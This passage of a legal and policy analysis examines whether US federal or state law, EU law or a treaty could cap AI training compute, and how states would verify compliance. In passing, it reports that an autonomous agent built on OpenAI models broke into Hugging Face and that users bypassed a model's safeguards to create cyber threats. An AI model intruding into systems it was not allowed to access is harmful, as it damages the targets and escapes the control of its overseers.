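Congress would have to decide separately whether to restrict private developers, who could otherwise train larger models than the government's own. It would also be regulating a project it had paid for and might want to see succeed, as it did with the carriers. If every increase in the limit required a new law, members might still be tempted to raise it, but they would at least have to vote on each increase in public.

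## Could US law impose a ceiling on private developers?

Congress could probably forbid anyone in the United States to carry out a training run above a ceiling such as 1e26 FLOP, if it stated the ceiling plainly in the statute. The president probably could not impose the same ceiling without Congress. No US court has ruled on a law like this, so both conclusions are inferred from decisions on other subjects, such as wheat, encryption software and a railway station.

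*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) analyses two related measures: a licensing system for training and releasing models, and a law that would make some AI research secret. Neither is a ceiling, because a licensed developer may train a model of any size that the regulator approves, and secrecy rules limit what researchers publish. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, calls the work a starting point because its subject lies outside the expertise of the MIRI team that supervised it.

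### Can Congress regulate training?

Congress has no general power to regulate business, so it would most likely base a ceiling on its power to regulate commerce among the states. A developer could argue that training isn't commerce, because the work may happen in a single building, on the company's own chips, and the company might never sell the model.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). A federal law meant to support wheat prices limited Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, to 11.1 acres of wheat. He sowed 23 acres and owed a penalty of $117. Filburn objected that the extra wheat was for his own farm, partly to feed his animals. The Court upheld the quota because a farmer who grows his own wheat doesn't buy it, and many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court applied this reasoning to cannabis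 that patients grew at home.

Frontier training is an easier case than either. A run of 1e26 FLOP costs roughly $100 million at 2025 rental prices, and the developer buys or rents its chips in a national market. The Court's limits on the commerce power would not help a developer much. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995) it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun is not an economic activity. In 2012 a majority of the justices agreed that the commerce power does not let Congress make people buy health insurance. A ceiling would restrict an economic activity and would not force anyone to buy anything.

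Congress has also capped private production for safety reasons. Under the Controlled Substances Act, the Drug Enforcement Administration sets a national production limit each year for certain drugs, such as oxycodone, and divides it among registered manufacturers, which may not legally exceed their quotas. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 limited production of most chlorofluorocarbons, which destroy the ozone layer, to 85% of the 1986 level in 1991 and 50% in 1995, and banned it from 2000, with narrow exceptions. The law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) speed up this schedule, and the agency moved the ban forward to 1996.

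These laws are better legal precedents for an AI ceiling than the F-22 caps because they bind private companies that spend their own money. The wheat quota also limited an input, acreage, as a compute ceiling would. A farmer who grew more wheat on his allotted acres could sell the whole crop, just as a developer with better methods could train a more capable model under the same compute ceiling.

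### Is training a model speech?

Developers would probably rely mainly on the First Amendment, which bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. They could argue that a language model exists to produce text, that the software used to make it is a form of expression, and that Congress could not limit the size of a model any more than it could limit the size of a printing press.

Lower courts have partly accepted the argument about software. In the 1990s the government treated encryption programs as munitions and required a licence to export them. Daniel Bernstein sued because the rules stopped him from publishing an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court ruled in his favour and treated his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, as protected speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case,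 and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court agreed that source code is protected, but said that judges should also consider what the code does when it runs. The Supreme Court has never settled the question.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss. They think it probably does not protect weights, which are machine instructions that people can't read. They also expect courts to protect a model's output as the speech of the person using the model.

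The hypothetical act would not directly restrict any of these, because it would only stop a developer from running its chips beyond a certain number of operations. A developer could still publish and teach any training method, and people could keep using every existing model. Mark and Scher place hardware outside the First Amendment, but they were not considering a limit on calculation, so applying their view to such a limit extends their argument.

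They warn that if the First Amendment protects AI, an outright ban on development would come close to a "classic prior restraint", an order that forbids speech before it happens. Courts almost never allow these. The government would have to prove that the speech would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, a standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. A compute ceiling would very likely fail that test, because one of the main arguments for a ceiling is that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model, so the government could hardly prove that a particular run would.

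However, the definition of a prior restraint that Mark and Scher cite covers orders that forbid communications, and a training run doesn't communicate anything to anyone. A court would more likely start from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The Court set out four conditions for laws that regulate conduct but also burden expression.

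| Condition | The government's case for a ceiling | The developer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Congress has the power to pass the law | It may regulate commerce, as in *Wickard* | Training is an internal activity |
| The law serves an important interest | It would help prevent attacks and accidents involving AI | The danger is speculative |
| That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression | The same figure applies whatever a model says | Lawmakers fear some of the text that models produce, such as instructions for weapons |
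| The law burdens expression no more than it needs to | Developers can still train smaller models | Compute is a poor measure of danger, so the act bans harmless models |

The government should be able to meet the second condition. Mark and Scher note that courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI destruction. Since then, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models has broken into Hugging Face, which gives Congress at least one real incident to cite. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court also gave Congress considerable room to act on predictions about national security. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and unanimously upheld the law.

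The fourth condition is harder to meet, and meeting it depends largely on where Congress sets the ceiling. A ceiling of 1e27 FLOP would affect a few very large companies, while the 1e24 ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty would also bind universities and would prohibit training models similar to dozens that people already use without disaster. Congress would need much better evidence to defend the lower figure, although a court applying *O'Brien* would not require Congress to choose the least restrictive option.

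If a court decided that the act was really aimed at the content of AI speech, it would apply strict scrutiny, which would require the government to show a compelling interest and a law closely tailored to it. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) would help the government show a compelling interest. In that case the Supreme Court let the government forbid an aid group to train two designated terrorist organisations in peaceful dispute resolution, without evidence that either was about to attack the United States. But the government would have serious trouble showing close tailoring, since a compute ceiling would forbid harmless large models and allow dangerous small ones.

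Developers would also cite a 1983 Supreme Court case about a Minnesota tax on ink and paper. The state exempted the first $100,000 that each publication used in a year, so only a few large newspapers paid. The Court struck down the tax because it singled out the press, and a small group within the press. A compute ceiling would also burden an input and affect only a few companies. Congress could reduce this legal risk by covering every kind of AI model, including those that forecast the weather or design proteins, rather than singling out models that produce language.

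Exceptions would create a similar problem, because letting officials approve larger runs case by case would partly turn the act into a licensing system. According to Mark and Scher, a licensing system that restricts speech needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. A flat ceiling, by contrast, gives officials no discretion to abuse. MIRI's exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars would be useful, but a developer refused permission for a general chatbot could claim that the government had favoured some subjects over others.

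### Would a dollar ceiling be easier to challenge?

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on what people may give to political candidates but struck down limits on what candidates and their supporters may spend. It reasoned that nearly every way of reaching a large audience costs money, so a limit on spending reduces the amount of speech. A developer could argue that a ceiling on training costs also reduces speech.

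*Buckley* does not protect all spending by companies that produce speech. The limits in that case applied to money spent on political speech, which the Constitution protects most strongly. Training costs mostly pay for chips and electricity, and the company may use the finished model for tasks such as sorting invoices. But most of a film's budget also pays for things other than speech, and Congress surely could not forbid studios to spend more than $100 million on a film. The government would have to persuade a court that a general-purpose model is more like a machine that can do many jobs, including writing, than like a film.

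The legal risk would therefore depend on which spending the ceiling counts. A ceiling on chip spending alone would be fairly safe. One that also counted payments to authors for their books, or to people who write sample answers, would be riskier because it would limit what a developer could spend on other people's writing. This gives Congress a legal reason to exclude spending on data and staff, although doing so would make the ceiling easier to avoid.

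A FLOP ceiling is safer than a dollar ceiling, but the reasoning in *Buckley* extends beyond money. In a footnote, the Court compared being free to speak under a spending limit to being free to drive as far as one likes on a single tank of petrol. That analogy fits a compute ceiling even better than a dollar ceiling. The better defence of either ceiling is that it regulates how a tool is made and leaves people free to say what they like with existing tools.

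### Would the government have to pay compensation?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Mark and Scher mention that developers might claim compensation for money they had already spent on a model, but their study does not cover the issue. The issue is more pressing for a ceiling than for a licence, because a developer seeking a licence at least has a chance of approval.

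The government would not seize anything under the hypothetical act. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers when it required them to hand over part of their crop. The Court acknowledged that a limit on production might cost a grower just as much, but said the Constitution treats the two differently.

Courts use a test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) to judge most rules that only restrict how property is used. The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above the station, and the city refused permission because the station was a landmark. The Court considered how much the restriction cost the owner, how far it upset the owner's reasonable expectations for its investment, and what kind of government action it was. The owner lost, partly because it could keep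 running the station as before.

A developer could also keep using its chips to serve customers or train smaller models. The 16,000 H100s in the earlier example cost about $500 million. If the developer rented them all out at $2 an hour each, they would bring in about $280 million a year before electricity and other running costs. A ceiling might lower the rental price by reducing demand for chips, but it would be unlikely to make them worthless.

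A developer would have a stronger claim that the act upset its expectations if it had already begun a large run when the act passed. Congress could let such runs finish, but other companies might then rush to start runs before the deadline. Later investors would find it harder to claim surprise, because the federal government has previously applied special rules to runs above 1e26 FLOP and some companies have said they would pause development if their safeguards fell behind.

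A temporary ban is not automatically a taking either. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court declined to treat a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe as a taking in itself and said courts should apply the *Penn Central* test. But it suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. The Sanders–Casar pause has no end date, so it could easily last more than a year.

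Chips also lose value much faster than land. If a chip has a useful life of four years, a pause of 32 months would use up two thirds of it. A developer whose chips had to stand idle for that long would have a stronger claim than the landowners at Lake Tahoe, who still had their land at the end. A ceiling that allowed other uses of the chips would be much easier to defend than an order to switch them off.

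A developer that won its case would not necessarily defeat the ceiling, because the usual remedy is compensation. But the amounts could be enormous. OpenAI alone committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Objections based on fairness are weaker. Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold such economic rules if they have any rational connection to a legitimate purpose. Congress doesn't have to give each company a hearing before it passes a general law. A regulator accusing a particular developer of exceeding the ceiling would normally have to give it notice and a hearing first, but Mark and Scher note that officials may act immediately in an emergency, as when a city seizes spoiled food. A mistaken order to halt a training run would do limited damage. The developer could save the weights and resume later, and leaving 16,000 chips idle would cost it about $770,000 a day at $2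 per chip per hour.

### Who may set the number?

Congress could write a ceiling of 1e26 FLOP into the act, but the right figure may change as training methods improve, so lawmakers may want an agency to adjust it. How far Congress can delegate that decision depends on two doctrines.

The first concerns how much power Congress may delegate to an agency. Congress must provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for lack of one in only two cases, both in 1935. In the earlier case, *Panama Refining*, Congress had let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas without saying when he should do so.

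The Court has since accepted very broad instructions. In 2001 it unanimously upheld the EPA's power to set air quality limits at the level "requisite to protect the public health". In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld, by six votes to three, a system in which a federal agency sets the fees that telephone companies pay into a universal service fund. The majority rejected the challengers' argument that a law that raises money must contain a numerical limit or rate. A law telling an agency to set a compute ceiling at the level needed to prevent specified catastrophes would therefore probably survive a similar challenge. But three justices dissented in 2025, so Congress would be safer if it gave the agency more guidance.

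The second doctrine, known as the major questions doctrine, requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not use its general power over power-plant emissions to push electricity generation from coal towards gas and renewables. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive, but they decide for themselves what the law means.

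Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing raises a major question, and a ceiling would raise a bigger one. An act that told the commerce secretary to "set a maximum amount of compute for training runs" should satisfy the major questions doctrine. The SAFE AI Act draft mentions only "inputs", so a company would have more room to argue that Congress had not authorised a compute ceiling.

| Who sets the ceiling | Main legal risk | How it changes |
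|---|---|---|
| Congress sets one figure | None from delegation | Congress passes a new act |
| Congress sets a figure for each year | None from delegation | Automatically, according to a forecast that may be wrong |
| An agency sets it within a range and by criteria in the act | A court may find the agency's reasons inadequate | The agency makes a new rule |
| An agency relies on a general power over AI safety | A court may find that Congress never authorised a ceiling | The agency makes a new rule, if it has the power at all |

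Another advantage of setting the figure in a statute is that Congress does not have to explain why it chose 1e26 rather than 2e26. An agency must give reasons, and a court can strike down its rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if those reasons are poor. An agency could show that more compute tends to produce more capable models, but no study identifies the point at which they become dangerous. However, courts allow agencies some freedom to draw lines when the science is uncertain.

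Agencies are also slow. Mark and Scher write that the White House may take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House may take another 90 days to review the final version. Together these steps can take eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the rate MIRI cites, it would halve in those eight months. A ceiling based on evidence from the start of the process would then be twice as high as intended by the time it took effect.

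Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt an AI regulator from these steps. The agency could then adjust the ceiling quickly, but companies and the public would have less chance to catch its mistakes. In a compromise modeled on the Clean Air Act, Congress could set a declining schedule and let the agency tighten it, subject to stated criteria. The agency could not raise the ceiling above the schedule, so companies would have to lobby Congress for any increase.

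### What could the president do without a new act?

#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to direct private industry for national defence. Its strongest powers are in Title I. The government regularly uses one of them to move its own orders to the front of a company's queue, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Another lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary for national defence. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has hardly used it since.

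Chips are materials or facilities, and cloud computing is a service, so the wording of the Defense Production Act could be stretched to cover a limit on training. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* describes how the government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its licensing conditions, or order other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous frontier models. Either could have much the same effect as a ceiling. The institute calls such measures an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act and thinks them unlikely.

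Commentators disagree about whether the act allows restrictions of this kind at all. Mark and Scher argue that Congress meant it to secure supplies for defence, not to restrict them. The Institute for Law & AI considers a similar argument, that the act is about production rather than restriction, legally dubious. Copper rationing restricted civilian manufacturers, but the government did it to get copper for weapons. A president who capped training because the military needed the chips would have a reasonable case, provided the military then used them, but one who capped it because large models are dangerous would be using a supply law for a different purpose. Before using Title I to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and that defence needs cannot be met otherwise without serious disruption.

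The act's history also counts against a broad reading. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, the act originally included an express power to impose wage ceilings, which Congress allowed to expire. This suggests that Congress granted the power to impose ceilings explicitly when it wanted the president to have it.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act for nearly the opposite purpose, to make Anthropic supply its model Claude to the Pentagon without the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein notes that a credible threat may change a company's behaviour even if the government would lose in court. A threat to ration chips could have the same effect.

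The status of the Defense Production Act in late 2026 is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that a defence law passed in December 2025 moved the act's expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, and describes a bill that would extend the act for five years. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that in early September the president signed a stopgap law that funds most federal agencies until 11 December. In October the administration announced up to $150 million for fuel production under Title III of the act, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The announcement suggests that the funding power was still in force, but it does not settle whether the president could still use Title I.

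Section 708 of the same act allows companies to make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and protects them from antitrust lawsuits for carrying out those agreements. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that AI companies could use this section to agree on how fast to increase the size of training runs. Such an agreement would avoid most of the constitutional objections, but any company could refuse to join.

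#### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block or prohibit many kinds of transactions after declaring a national emergency. President Trump used it to impose tariffs, but the Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that it does not authorize them. The relevant section lists nine things the president may do, including "regulate" and "prohibit", but does not mention tariffs or duties.

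A training ceiling is a prohibition, so it fits these words better than a tariff does. But the text also requires the emergency to come mainly from outside the United States, and it lets the president control only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. An American company that trains a model on American-owned chips in Texas does not obviously meet either condition. The government could point to the company's foreign shareholders, but on that reading the president could control the internal operations of almost every large American company.

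The part of the ruling that relied on the major questions doctrine did not have a majority. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency laws, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him on that point. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary reading of the statute. A president who relied on IEEPA to impose a ceiling would therefore have to convince some justices who are suspicious of sweeping claims of power and others who would ask where the statute mentions domestic training.

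#### Export controls

The Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone exports certain goods, software or technical data. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States can count as an export. Unlike most of the Defense Production Act, this power has no expiry date. The department has used it since 2022 to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained above 1e26 FLOP, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

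On 12 June 2026 the department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. HSF Kramer, an international law firm, says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Days earlier Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards for public use. The government cited reports that users could bypass those safeguards to create cyber threats. Anthropic had 90 minutes to block access by every foreign national. It could not tell which users were American, so it switched the models off worldwide.

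The government allowed a limited group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had chosen to negotiate, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued the government.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group that supported the challenge to the encryption rules in the 1990s, objected to the controls. It argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same free speech concerns as restricting encryption software. It also called the controls arbitrary, because other companies' models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary testing scheme. EFF suspected that the controls might be another punishment for Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its limits on military use.

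The first objection would partly apply to a ceiling, which would leave existing models available but keep the public from ever getting larger ones. The second would not apply if the ceiling bound every developer equally. EFF accepts that real cybersecurity risks may eventually justify rules that are limited, rational and evenhanded.

The June action concerned who could use two finished models. Anthropic could have trained a model ten times larger that week without violating the controls, because a training run by Americans in the United States is not an export. The department could make large runs inconvenient by requiring a licence for foreign researchers at American companies to work on the models, but a company could still complete a run of any size with staff who did not need a licence.

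Informal pressure might achieve more. An executive order of 2 June set up the voluntary testing scheme and stated that it created no mandatory licence for developing or releasing models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the controls imposed on Anthropic ten days later made the scheme voluntary "in name only". On 26 June OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a wider release. A president could tell companies privately that he would not approve the release of models above a certain size. That would deter a company that needed to sell its next model, but not one that mainly wanted to use it for its own research.

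Companies would also struggle to challenge such pressure in court, because there might be no formal order to contest. Even formal export controls are largely exempt from the ordinary rules on judicial review. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create an explicit, temporary power to restrict AI models, with public disclosure and access to the courts. A similar power over training would give the president firmer legal ground than he has now and developers a clearer way to challenge its use.

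### What could a state do?

States have general authority to protect public safety, so they don't need to rely on the commerce power. Unless Congress overrides state law, California could forbid training runs above 1e26 FLOP within its borders. The ban would face the same free speech and property objections as a federal act. A company based in San Francisco could also avoid it by renting chips in Texas and supervising the run from its office.

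California could respond by applying its ceiling to any company with an office in the state, wherever the chips are. This would be legally riskier because the Constitution's commerce clause limits how states may regulate interstate trade, and a company could object that California was directly controlling work in Texas.

A state law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it regulated sales. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs it affects. By the same reasoning, California could ban in-state sales of any model trained above the ceiling, as long as it treated local and outside companies alike. A developer would then have to choose between exceeding the ceiling and selling its model to Californians. The law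 would also need to cover smaller models trained on the large model's outputs, or the developer could sell those instead.

A sales ban is easier to defend under the commerce clause but harder under the First Amendment. It would stop Californians from using an existing model that people in Nevada could use freely. Such a ban resembles the release restrictions that Mark and Scher analyse, so the state might have to provide the same safeguards as a licensing system.

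States could also use tax breaks to discourage training runs above the ceiling. Many exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and they could limit the exemption to operators that refuse to host such runs. A company could still train a larger model if it gave up the tax break, and it might well do so for a run worth several hundred million dollars. It could also move to a state with no such condition.

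## Could the European Union or a treaty impose a ceiling?

The EU could probably ban the sale in Europe of any model trained above a ceiling, wherever the training took place. Banning the training itself would be legally harder, and the EU has no authority over training runs in Texas or Inner Mongolia. A ceiling that covered both places would require the United States and China to agree to it and check each other's data centres. In December 2026 they were discussing how to warn each other about AI accidents, but they were not discussing limits on developers' compute.

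### The EU's power over the internal market

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power to do so, and they give it no power specifically over AI. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to make the internal market work better. A ceiling would most likely have to rest on the same article. The European Commission would have to propose it, and it would need approval from the European Parliament and from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

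The EU's Court of Justice checks whether such a law helps the market. In 2000 it annulled a directive against nearly all tobacco advertising, partly because banning adverts on café ashtrays and parasols did not help trade between member states. A law may also prevent future obstacles to trade, but only if those obstacles are likely. The case for an EU ceiling would therefore be stronger if some member states had already begun to write different ceilings.

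Once the Court accepts that a law serves the market, it allows severe measures. In 2004 it upheld a ban on selling snus, a form of oral tobacco. In *Vodafone* (2010) it upheld a maximum price for mobile phone calls made abroad, because member states would otherwise probably have set different limits. The price cap is the closer precedent, since it set a numerical maximum for private companies.

These laws dealt with things that companies sell. It is harder to see how banning a company from training a model only for its own research would help the market. The EU could argue that uneven national rules would draw data centres to the most permissive country and distort competition. If the Court rejected that argument, the EU could fall back on Article 352, which covers gaps in its powers but requires every member state's government to agree. National security remains the responsibility of each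 member state, so a ceiling would probably not apply to a model that France trained for its own armed forces.

The Commission would also have less freedom to adjust a ceiling than it has with the AI Act's 1e25 threshold, which it can change itself. The EU treaties require Parliament and the member states to decide the essential elements of a law. The figure above which training becomes illegal looks essential, so Parliament and the member states would probably have to set it, or at least limit the Commission to a narrow range.

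### Proportionality and the freedom to conduct a business

EU laws must be proportionate: they must suit their aim, go no further than necessary and not impose burdens disproportionate to their benefits. Developers would argue that a milder law already exists, because the AI Act lets the Commission order a dangerous model off the market. The Commission could reply that such an order comes too late if someone steals the model before its release or if its developer loses control of it.

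The Court usually overturns the legislature's technical choices only if they are manifestly inappropriate. EU judges also allow some precautionary measures. In 2002 a lower EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists disagreed about the danger to people, but it added that a purely hypothetical risk would not justify a ban. The Commission would therefore need some evidence, though not proof, that models above the ceiling could be dangerous.

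The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, but the EU's Court of Justice lets legislators limit it for many reasons. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court upheld a rule requiring a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to let competitors show short extracts almost for free. A developer under a ceiling could still sell its existing models and train smaller ones. Universities could also rely on the Charter's protection of scientific research, which would matter most under a ceiling as low as 1e24 FLOP.

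### Models trained outside Europe

The EU often sets conditions for its market that depend on what companies do elsewhere. In 2011 the Court of Justice let it charge airlines for the emissions of an entire transatlantic flight if the flight took off or landed in the EU. In 2016 the Court held that cosmetics companies could not rely on animal tests done elsewhere to show that an ingredient was safe enough to sell in the EU.

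By the same reasoning, the EU could refuse to admit any model trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. It should apply the rule equally to European and foreign models, so that the rule survives challenges in EU courts and complies with world trade rules. But the Commission would have to find out how much compute a company in California had used, and it has no right to send inspectors there. The rule also would not cover a company that kept the model for its own use.

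### What the draft treaty would require

A treaty could cover these runs. The most fully worked out draft, by Scher and colleagues, sets a ceiling of 1e24 FLOP. Any state could join, but they think the United States and China have to lead. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, whereas if both countries stopped, the next country would probably take a couple of years.

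Under Article IV, each state would promise not to carry out training runs above the ceiling or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. A state that discovered such a run would have to stop and report it. The treaty's technical body could also pause a smaller, approved run if the model began to show worrying abilities. The draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so governments would not have to argue about a developer's intentions.

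The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council, which decides by consensus, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Neither could therefore raise the ceiling alone, which protects the agreement from a government that changes its mind. But either could also stop a lower ceiling from lasting more than 30 days, even if better training methods had made smaller runs dangerous.

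The same rule could weaken inspections. Article III requires the council to approve challenge inspections, which are visits to sites where a state suspects cheating. Under this wording, either country could block a visit to its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

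States that stayed out of the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 similarly barred its parties from trading ozone-destroying chemicals with outsiders, and every country eventually joined. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

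The draft goes much further than a trade ban. Only parties may own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised, and the draft's supporters could move from sanctions to disrupting a project in a state that refused. Under general international law, a treaty doesn't bind states that have not accepted it. An agreement between the United States and China would not give either a legal right to attack a data centre in a third country. The UN Charter forbids such an attack except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

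### Making it binding in the United States

The president could submit such an agreement to the Senate as a treaty, which needs the support of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. Or Congress could approve it by ordinary law, as it did in 1972 with the first US–Soviet agreement to limit nuclear missile launchers. That requires a simple majority in each house, though ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes.

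A president might also sign an executive agreement without asking Congress. This would be quick, but it could commit him only to things he already has the power to do, which probably don't include capping private training. A law on arms control forbids the government from limiting American "armaments" in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Whether a commercial AI model counts as an armament is unclear.

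Even after the Senate approved a treaty, a company that exceeded the ceiling would probably face no penalty until Congress passed a law to enforce it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that many treaties bind the country internationally without becoming enforceable in American courts. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and Congress passed the law that applied it to private companies 18 months later. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run of 1e24 FLOP after such a delay would achieve about as much as a run of 5e24 FLOP before it, so Congress would do better to pass the law when the Senate approves the treaty.

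A treaty would not remove the free speech objections, because the Supreme Court does not let treaties override the Constitution. It also would not bind later presidents very firmly. In 2019 President Trump took the United States out of a treaty on medium-range missiles without a Senate vote. A ceiling in an ordinary statute would stay in force after such a withdrawal until Congress repealed it.

### How states would check each other

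The audits described earlier rely largely on a company's own logs, but a rival state would not rely on those. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party would have 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100s into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had confirmed their destruction. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

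The 65-day run from the earlier example could start and finish before the first register was due. Scher and colleagues therefore mention a faster schedule for the biggest sites, in which states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100s within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 within another 30 days.

*How to Catch a GPU* divides verification into three tasks: stopping misuse in known data centres, keeping new chips out of unknown ones, and finding chips that are already hidden.

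| Task | What states could use now | What needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Stop misuse in known data centres | Resident inspectors, cameras, cutting the power | Secure monitoring inside the chip; proof of what a run did that keeps the code secret |
| Keep new chips out of unknown ones | Monitoring of the few chip factories, export controls, registers | Ways to find small secret factories, if these ever become practical |
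| Find hidden chips | Satellites, sales records, electricity data, informants | A reliable way to find small sites |

In a known data centre, inspectors have to tell training from inference. They can measure how much power the chips draw and how much data they exchange, and rerun part of a declared job to check the result. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that monitoring built into the chip, secure against a competent state that fears being caught, is two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would need to be on site. If they still could not be sure, the operator could switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm they were off, but the data centre would then stop serving customers too.

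New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced AI processors, three firms supply the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Inspectors at these companies could track each chip from the factory to a registered building.

Hidden chips are the main weakness in enforcing a ceiling. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has located the data centres that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. About 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million have Chinese owners. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could certainly find more. Satellites can reliably detect facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s,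 mainly by their cooling equipment.

How much this matters depends on the ceiling. The table shows how easy Scher and colleagues judge a site is to find and how long its chips would need at 40% of top speed.

| H100s at the site | Can other states find it? | Time to reach 1e24 FLOP | Time to reach 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 3 days | 10 months |
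| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | With great difficulty | 10 months | 79 years |

To enforce a ceiling of 1e26, states would have to find sites with thousands of chips, which they can probably do. For a ceiling of 1e24, they would have to find sites with only a few hundred chips. Aguirre and Al Ramiah et al. each propose a ceiling, but neither proposal includes any of the detection methods listed in *How to Catch a GPU*.

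The paper covers only technical feasibility. When it calls a method sufficient, it assumes that China and the United States would let each other's inspectors live in their best data centres. Governments would be even less willing to open military sites. Older arms control treaties eased this problem by barring each side from interfering with the other's satellites and other remote sensors, and the draft treaty would do the same.

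### Would enforcement get harder with time?

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later want to. He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder. He judges only four reversible, such as states refusing inspections, and five almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the release of a dangerous model.

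Chips spread as companies and governments buy more of them, and a government that expected a ban might stockpile chips first. Developers could also learn to train one model across many small sites, each below the monitoring threshold. A cap on the memory of unmonitored chips might prevent this. If it did not, states would have to monitor smaller sites, which are harder to find.

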